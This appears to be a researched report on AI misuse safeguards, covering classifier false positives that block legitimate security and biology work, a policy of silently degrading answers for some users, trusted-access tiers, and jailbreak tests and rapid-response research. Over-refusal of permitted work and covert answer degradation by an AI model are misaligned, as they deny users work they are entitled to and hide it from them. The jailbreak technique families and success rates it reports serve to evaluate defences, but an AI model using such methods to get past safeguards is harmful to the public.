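### How often do the safeguards stop harmless work?

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes the blocks that Anthropic wanted, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many requests. The average is a poor guide to the rate in any one profession, because a novelist may never see the fallback, while O'Reilly saw it on every turn.

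AINauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that after Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, it scored about 10 points lower on the outside benchmark Apex Sway than it had in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involve monitoring running software. The size of the drop is uncertain because AINauten is a news aggregator and this is a single benchmark, but a drop is consistent with Anthropic's account of more interruptions to routine coding.

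Anthropic has since narrowed its safeguards twice, first in biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the model could outperform experts on some complex tasks and because harmful biology often resembles medical research. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company narrowed the block. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked a range of experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples produced from those rules. In its tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

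Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and help doctors with more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous content, a much vaguer claim than the 85% figure.

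The second change came with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives than under the old safeguards. Part of that drop comes from the decision to permit vulnerability finding in source code rather than from a more accurate classifier.

To test the new safeguards, Anthropic took cybersecurity-related conversations from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Using real conversations makes the test more realistic than using invented prompts, but the language model that sorted them could make some of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

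Refusal training seems to cause few of the false positives. When Anthropic tested the models without their classifiers on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API, and Fable 5.1 refused none. On the Claude website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, the rates were 0.59% and 0.34%. The test covered many subjects besides cybersecurity, so the rates for security work could be higher.

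Security professionals complain about other companies' models too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across frontier models. Vaughan found dozens of cases on the public page where Codex users report problems. These reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people rarely file a report when everything works. Fortune (2026) names Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, among those affected by refusals of legitimate security work.

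OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is stricter about cybersecurity than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the inappropriate requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for Sol. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version also won't write proof-of-concept exploits, the small demonstrations defenders use to show that a flaw is real.

OpenAI nevertheless says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That could be true even if Astra refuses more of the risky-looking work that defenders do, as long as it has become more helpful with harmless questions in general.

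Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to the complaints in similar ways. Anthropic says it is refining its classifiers, and recommends that people whose security work doesn't run on Fable 5.1 use Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cyber Safety* that the system may flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, and directs professionals to trusted access.

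### Trusted access

Since a classifier can't tell whether the sender of a request has permission, trusted access relies on checking the customer instead.

Anthropic lifts safeguards mainly through Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, which it sells at the same price. It can also lift them one field at a time. At launch, it planned to give selected biologists a version that removed the biology and chemistry restrictions but kept the cybersecurity ones. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program for them.

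With the 5.1 models, Anthropic added another way for customers to benefit from its less restricted model, Mythos 5.1. Claude Security, a product available to every Claude Enterprise customer, uses the model to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. It does not let customers ask the model for whatever they like.

OpenAI announced the programme as a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was acting as a precaution. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. Vaughan's *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*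 (2026) lists four access levels as of May, from ordinary users, who face no checks, to invited researchers, who get a specially trained model.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reported how often its models completed requests for advanced and risky security tasks:

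| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model completed almost no more of the advanced requests in the test than it did with the filters on. Its refusal training was evidently enough to stop nearly all of them. OpenAI therefore had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to complete more of them. Because the test covers only advanced tasks, it doesn't measure how much Daybreak Blue helps with everyday defence.

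One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a tool that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber provides it, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses with or without Daybreak Blue. Both security testers and thieves could use such a tool, so preventing misuse depends heavily on OpenAI's checks of its customers. These include proof of identity, monitoring and legal statements about how customers will use the model. Since 1 September OpenAI has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that make it much harder to log in with a stolen password.

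As its models have become more capable, OpenAI has required more approval for the same relaxed treatment. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak listed these rules:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
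| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Under the November rules, Blue gives access to those abilities only inside an organisation that already has Red. Individuals can apply for Blue but, with some exceptions, not for Red. An independent researcher with Blue therefore normally faces the same safeguards on Astra as a member of the public.

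After a business is approved, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects. Approved members may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't build it into a product for their own customers. Some safeguards remain even under Red. These conditions make it harder for an abuser to use someone else's access, but they suit a large security department better than a volunteer who maintains free software.

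### Throttling that users cannot see

Anthropic notifies users when Fable 5 falls back to another model, but at launch it also throttled Fable 5 without notifying them. This throttling applied to people using the model to develop other frontier language models, for instance by designing specialised chips or the systems that train models across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer them itself, but less effectively. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

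Anthropic named three possible methods. It could alter the user's prompt before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could retrain a small part of the model so that the model responds less effectively. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

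Anthropic justified the policy by saying that recent models can speed up the development of new ones. It also said that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing the ban with technical measures would avoid helping the companies most willing to break it. Willison replied that he did not want a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals. According to his update, Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread outrage among researchers.

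One argument for hiding a restriction is that if a notice appears every time the classifier fires, an attacker can reword the request until the notice stops. Anthropic accounts for this in its own testing with an automated attacker that learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can go back and try another approach.

But hidden throttling does more damage than visible throttling when the classifier flags a legitimate request. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, switch to another company's model or apply for trusted access. An engineer who sees no notice may spend days looking for the error in her own work, or publish a poor result without knowing why it was poor. The developer also hears about fewer of the classifier's mistakes, because people can't report false positives they don't know about.

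OpenAI's early rerouting fell between the two. When Codex switched a request to GPT-5.2, its command-line program showed a notice and the API logs recorded which model had answered. OpenAI promised notices on "all surfaces" soon, which implies that some users were not yet getting them. A log entry naming the model helps an attacker less than an explanation of what triggered the switch would, and it still lets an honest customer see that a weaker model answered.

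## How well do safeguards hold when experts test them?

Sending risky requests to a weaker model protects people only if the classifiers recognise those requests even when someone disguises them. In 2026, one group of expert testers ran 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, while government testers found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two groups worked in different ways, so either result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was set up.

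### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a comparison of four companies' flagship models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and built software to combine them. The software drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team ran all 1,500 attacks on each model.

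The attacks were meant to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for specific technical details, and the other half were openly malicious. Outside specialists reviewed the technical half, partly to remove requests that could have an innocent purpose.

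Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three stages:

1. It tried each attack on 8 requests per field and kept those that worked on at least 4.
2. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the field. An attack that worked on at least three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

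A universal jailbreak in this test therefore needs to work in only one field, which is closer to Anthropic's use of the term than to CNAS's.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
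| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks did best in the same fields as the random ones, so SpaceXAI and Google could have found most of these weaknesses with cheap automated tests.

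FAR.AI also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was Fable 5's fallback model at launch, so an attacker sent there would have faced safeguards that also held in this test. Grok 4.5 was not clearly safer than its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four fields.

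### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 average for Grok 4.5 by dividing what it spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives a lower figure of $24 for cyberattacks alone.

These averages make the search look slightly too easy, because many of the jailbreaks are variations on one idea and an attacker also has to pay to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what one attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak in a given field. The table below shows this estimate alongside the share of harmful requests that each company's systems rejected before the model began to answer. FAR.AI sent these requests without any jailbreak, and each share is an average of the rates for technical and openly malicious requests.

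| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro: rejected in advance | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of a jailbreak | Grok 4.5: rejected in advance | Grok 4.5: cost of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 99% | Over $14,200 | 82% | Over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

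The random search found no universal jailbreaks for either model in biology, where both companies rejected most requests in advance. Both companies seem to have built a filter for the field that worried them most and relied largely on refusal training for the others. Grok 4.5's partial filter for chemistry didn't help much, since chemistry was the easiest field to break on that model.

Defences other than a filter in front of the model can also work. Anthropic's systems rejected every request to Fable 5 in advance, in all five fields. OpenAI's rejected most of the biology and cyberattack requests to GPT-5.6 Sol in advance, but only about 1% of those on chemistry and 8% of those on explosives. FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak for chemistry or explosives, so OpenAI's other layers must have stopped the attacks in those fields.

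Both cost estimates apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which a team of specialists built. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

### The Minimal Standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no one can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through any of the listed techniques, alone or combined.

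FAR.AI deliberately set a low standard. All the weaknesses it found belong to known types, and at least some competitors already defend their products against them. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its developer could have added, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to techniques the standard doesn't list. Besides filters and probes, FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and training the model not to let users override the developer's instructions. It also suggests that governments require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, which it plans to raise as attacks improve.

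Neither the standard nor the leaderboard measures false positives, which is a serious gap because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after the model returned with a stricter classifier, so some of its success may have come from blocking requests too broadly, including harmless ones from programmers. The result also doesn't show how the version that the US government objected to in June would have done.

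The test covered only chat, with no software that would let a model carry out a long task by itself. That matters most for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the 448 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may have produced instructions that would fail. The paper cites recent research suggesting that the most capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, so a developer shouldn't count on the instructions failing.

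### What does a zero show?

A search that finds no universal jailbreaks still limits how common they can be. If 0.3% of the random attacks that FAR.AI's software could generate were universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, the chance of finding none in 1,000 attempts would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. If the true rate were higher, finding none would be even less likely. FAR.AI can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate among such attacks is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

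A rate just under the 0.3% limit would still leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations. If the rate were 0.1%, FAR.AI would have had a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would find about ten.

The $14,200 comes from the same calculation and is roughly what an attacker would expect to spend if the true rate were at the limit. The real cost could be far higher, or no universal jailbreak of this kind may exist. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same figure because the search found nothing for either, which doesn't mean they are equally secure.

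The rule of three applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool, so it doesn't cover techniques that FAR.AI left out. The team deliberately excluded methods that keep adjusting an attack according to how the model responds. Timm and colleagues say these methods can work especially well against the best-defended models, but would have cost too much to run at this scale. The rule doesn't fully fit the 500 expert attacks either, because they reflect the habits of one red-teamer, and another might have tried different attacks.

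A score of zero can also result from a judge that misses successful attacks. FAR.AI used an automated system to decide whether each answer was harmful, and compared it with human judgments of 600 answers. The system wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes overall, including a third of those in biology and 11% of those in cyberattacks. If it missed them evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. This estimate rests on only 60 successful biology answers from a few models, and a very effective jailbreak may produce answers that are easier to recognise. Still, the zeros in biology are weaker evidence than the zeros in cyberattacks.

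### Testers who adapt

Skilled testers who can learn from each failure test safeguards harder than a fixed list of attacks does. Anthropic reported such a test in January 2026. According to CNAS, red-teamers made 198,000 attempts against the company's defences over more than 1,700 hours. They found some narrower jailbreaks but, for the first time in Anthropic's testing, no universal one.

Hours of testing are a better unit than the 198,000 attempts, though still a rough one, because attempts that reword the same idea aren't independent. The rule of three assumes independence, so it would be a mistake to use it on the attempts to claim a success rate below 1 in 66,000. If these testers would have found a universal jailbreak every 570 hours on average, they would have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The result therefore suggests that testers with similar skills and methods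 would need at least several hundred hours to find one.

Soon afterwards, in February, the UK AI Security Institute published a stronger automated method for finding jailbreaks in closed models. CNAS argues that this began a period in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red-teaming. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the institute couldn't test that version properly. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before OpenAI's changes, and the only public evidence of how well they worked afterwards is OpenAI's own account.

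FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 about two months later, and it was one of the models in which they found no weaknesses. The repair may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks may have missed a weakness that testers who adapt their attacks could still exploit. The published results don't show which, so a zero on the leaderboard isn't proof of security.

The results for Fable 5 also seem to conflict. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within hours. The jailbreak first worked in single-exchange conversations, and within days the institute had extended it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

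Both statements can be true, because CNAS doesn't say that this jailbreak was universal. Anthropic's claim is about the range of requests that a jailbreak unlocks, while the institute's progress from hours to days is about how long a task can run with the jailbreak still working. A jailbreak can work throughout a long task and still unlock only a few kinds of behaviour. Both accounts originate with Anthropic, which presumably saw no contradiction between them.

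But this distinction makes Anthropic's claim of "no universal jailbreak" less reassuring, because an attacker may not need a universal jailbreak if a narrow one provides help with a whole break-in. Experts could also have gotten past the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Experts still break the safeguards, but doing so has become harder over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of models from most of the leading developers, Xander Davies said that each success took much more work than it used to. The January result fits that trend, but the six hours for GPT-5.5 show that the trend isn't smooth and can differ between companies.

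### Different tests rank models differently

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, compared 15 closed models from five companies in the spring of 2026. It sent them about 30,000 single prompts and also made nearly 7,000 attacks spread over longer conversations, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports these success rates:

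| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |

For more than half of the 15 models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. The rate wasn't always higher in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8%, so a buyer who looked only at single prompts would have ranked it far too low.

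A model's settings also affect how well its safeguards hold. Attacks in conversation succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast in its default mode, and roughly half as often when Cisco turned on the model's reasoning, which makes it work through a problem before answering. Developers' model cards seldom give separate results for such settings. FAR.AI's attacks consisted of one message and, in some cases, a scripted follow-up, so the leaderboard may miss weaknesses that appear only when an attacker can respond to the model's answers.

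On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker that covers more models and more recent ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 54 models on each of two tests of safeguards, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

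| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan counts each harmful answer, while FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most requests in a field. A model could have a rate of 1.4% on Gray Swan's test and no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's.

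A low success rate per attempt can add up over many attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them at a success rate of 1.4% would have a 76% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that monitors its accounts may ban the attacker long before the hundredth, but the arithmetic helps explain why persistence works. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

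Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models whose names it hides, which should stop them from going easy on a company they like or concentrating on one they dislike. In its challenge of 16 to 27 November, participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, the lowest and highest rates among 24 models.

### Who is testing, and what can they show?

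According to GovAI's report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. For now, readers have to consider who ran a test and what the testers had access to.

| Tester | Access | Incentives | What the tests can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every layer of safeguards and every version up to launch | Wants to release the model, but would suffer from a public failure | Whether a change improved the safeguards, and which layer stopped an attack |
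| Government | Often versions from before release, if the developer agrees | Has no model to sell, but may need the developer's cooperation | Whether a skilled team can break the safeguards, and how long it takes |
| Independent group | Usually the same API as customers, sometimes special versions | Gets attention for striking results, and may also work for developers | How companies compare under the same conditions |

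Developers know the most about their own safeguards, but they usually compare a new model with their previous one. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison can be true and useful, but customers can't use it to judge whether Astra is more secure than a competitor's model.

Developers publish some unflattering results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the November models, which reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" during development. OpenAI then adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. This admission is more credible than a claim of success because the company had a reason to leave it out. The regressions also mean that a newer model can start out easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces.

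Independent groups have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan tests models privately for AI companies and developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself, has full control over what it publishes and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's own model had the worst result in the November challenge, which is some evidence of Gray Swan's independence.

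Most outsiders can test only the finished product, so they can't tell whether a single layer of safeguards is blocking all the harmful requests. But OpenAI gave SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards turned off. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model for help evading the checks that companies make before manufacturing DNA for a customer. With all of OpenAI's safeguards on, the model refused every time. With the biology classifiers off, though, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions.

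The classifiers were the only effective safeguard against these requests, so anyone who got past them, or had trusted access without them, could have obtained the model's help. Someone testing through the public API would have missed this because they would have seen a perfect score.

SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the model then refused every request in the test with the classifiers off. OpenAI released it on 17 November. An outside group can check a repair before launch if the developer provides the new version in time. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly do this for GPT-5.5.

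Even a test of the final version goes out of date, because developers keep adjusting their safeguards. SecureBio now regularly repeats another of its tests, which has 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. The harmless prompts measure false positives, which FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' scores barely changed between early October and early November. But one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, which a model card written at launch could not have included.

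## How quickly can a new jailbreak be closed, and is speed enough?

A safeguard that passes its tests can still fail later, when somebody thinks of a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers plan for this instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. In their approach, called jailbreak rapid response, a developer watches for new jailbreaks and updates its safeguards from a few examples, ideally before many people can exploit them. They proposed this partly because attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

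### Turning one example into a thousand

Suppose a developer discovers that its model answers forbidden questions when a user hides them in the comments of a computer program. Blocking that exact prompt would achieve little, because the attacker could change a few words. The strongest method that Peng and colleagues tested tries to block the whole family of attacks:

1. The developer collects one or more prompts that worked.
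2. A language model summarises the trick, then writes new prompts that use it to ask for other harmful things. In the study, it made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
3. The developer takes a classifier that reads prompts before they reach the main model, and trains it on the original prompts, the new variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as before.

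To test the idea, the team built a benchmark from six known types of attack. For example, an attacker might write the request in code, lead up to it over several messages, or fill a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving. After each update, the team tested the classifier on new attacks of the types it had learned from and on variants it had not seen. For instance, after the classifier learned from requests written in a simple cipher or as numbers, the team tested it on requests in Morse code.

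The team ran the benchmark on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, and compared five ways of using the examples:

| Method | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the classifier further on the attacks and variants | Best on both familiar attacks and unseen variants |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write search patterns, and blocks any prompt that matches one | Cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but did much worse on unseen variants |
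| Embeddings | Converts prompts into lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on those | Also did noticeably worse on unseen variants |
| Examples for the classifier | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt | Held up better on unseen variants than patterns or embeddings |
| Defensive reminder | Adds text to the user's prompt that counters similar attacks | Sometimes did better on unseen variants than on familiar attacks |

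With one example of each type of attack, fine-tuning cut the success rate by 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for unseen variants. If half the attacks in each group had worked before fine-tuning, about 1 in 500 familiar attacks and 1 in 30 unseen variants would still work.

The generated variants contributed a lot to this result. When the team fine-tuned the classifier without them, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar attacks and unseen variants. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each attack type, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Some variants were flawed, though. One was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked for a device to warn a community of an emergency. A classifier that learns from such mistakes could start blocking harmless requests.

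All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues judged the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for fine-tuning. But this part of the test was probably too easy. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and filters had already removed inappropriate content, so few would have looked like attacks. The fine-tuned classifier had also trained on prompts from the same collection. Security and biology researchers could see many more false positives than the benchmark suggests.

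The benchmark also measures speed by the number of examples rather than in hours, so it leaves out the time it takes to find a jailbreak, confirm it and release a new classifier. It assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered.

### What later studies found

Later studies support frequent updates but also show that updating works less well against completely new kinds of attack. These studies used different attacks and data from the 2024 benchmark, so they don't replicate its figures.

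For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and did not update it afterwards. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The team then retrained a classifier every week on its own labels, without new human ones. At a threshold where the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This worked as well as having people label every prompt, so developers may be able to automate much of the routine updating.

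Retraining a classifier on its own labels works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If an attack is completely new, the classifier may label it harmless and then be trained on that error. Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with several known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier had missed, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts.

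*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger drop for disguised harmful requests. LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12% of the same prompts after the researchers converted them into Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

Their own, far smaller classifier flags prompts that look unlike its original training data and updates itself from them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two training updates, although one attack took 38. These are steps in a training process, so the number of updates doesn't show how many hours or days a repair would take. After the updates, it scored 85% on familiar prompts, on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, but a service with millions of users would need far fewer errors.

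### How long do real repairs take?

Developers have adopted the general idea of responding rapidly to jailbreaks. When Anthropic activated stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, it said it would have to improve its systems rapidly as people discovered new jailbreaks.

However, published figures for the time between report and repair seem to be rare, and the clearest ones concern security flaws in a product, not jailbreaks for misuse. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working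 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day.

The security company Aurascape reported another flaw, in ChatGPT's Agent Mode, on 4 August 2025. It says OpenAI confirmed the flaw the same day and patched it within two weeks. Neither case is a good guide to how long it takes to close a jailbreak, because engineers may be able to fix a product flaw without retraining a classifier.

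OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent describes a process for fixing misuse jailbreaks but gives no repair times. A dedicated team collects reports from social media, a bug bounty and the product's own traffic. It checks that each jailbreak is reproducible and that the safeguards missed it, then patches the safeguards and decides whether the model needs retraining. Over four rounds of testing and patching, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it patched all seven.

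The institute kept testing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI dealt with more than a dozen of its detailed reports. The two teams met about once a week, but OpenAI doesn't say how long any of those repairs took.

Outsiders can find new jailbreaks quickly. SC Media reported that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, even though testers had already spent about 5,000 hours on it. The claims were unconfirmed, but a developer would still have had to investigate them on launch day.

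### How much does a faster repair help?

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that serious jailbreaks for a model appear at random and independently of each other, one every 60 days on average, and that each stays open for 18 days. On average, 18/60 or 0.3 jailbreaks are open at any moment, so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, which is about 95 days a year. If each jailbreak stays open for only 2 days, the chance falls to about 3%, or 12 days a year.

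The time taken to close a jailbreak is counted from when it becomes available to attackers, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If the developer takes 16 days to notice a jailbreak and 2 days to repair it, making the repair instant would reduce the 26% only to about 23%. Noticing the jailbreak sooner would help much more.

A better repair could also make new jailbreaks rarer. If blocking a whole family of attacks meant that serious jailbreaks appeared every 120 days instead of every 60, the chance that one was open at any given time would be about 14%, even if each still took 18 days to close.

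### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

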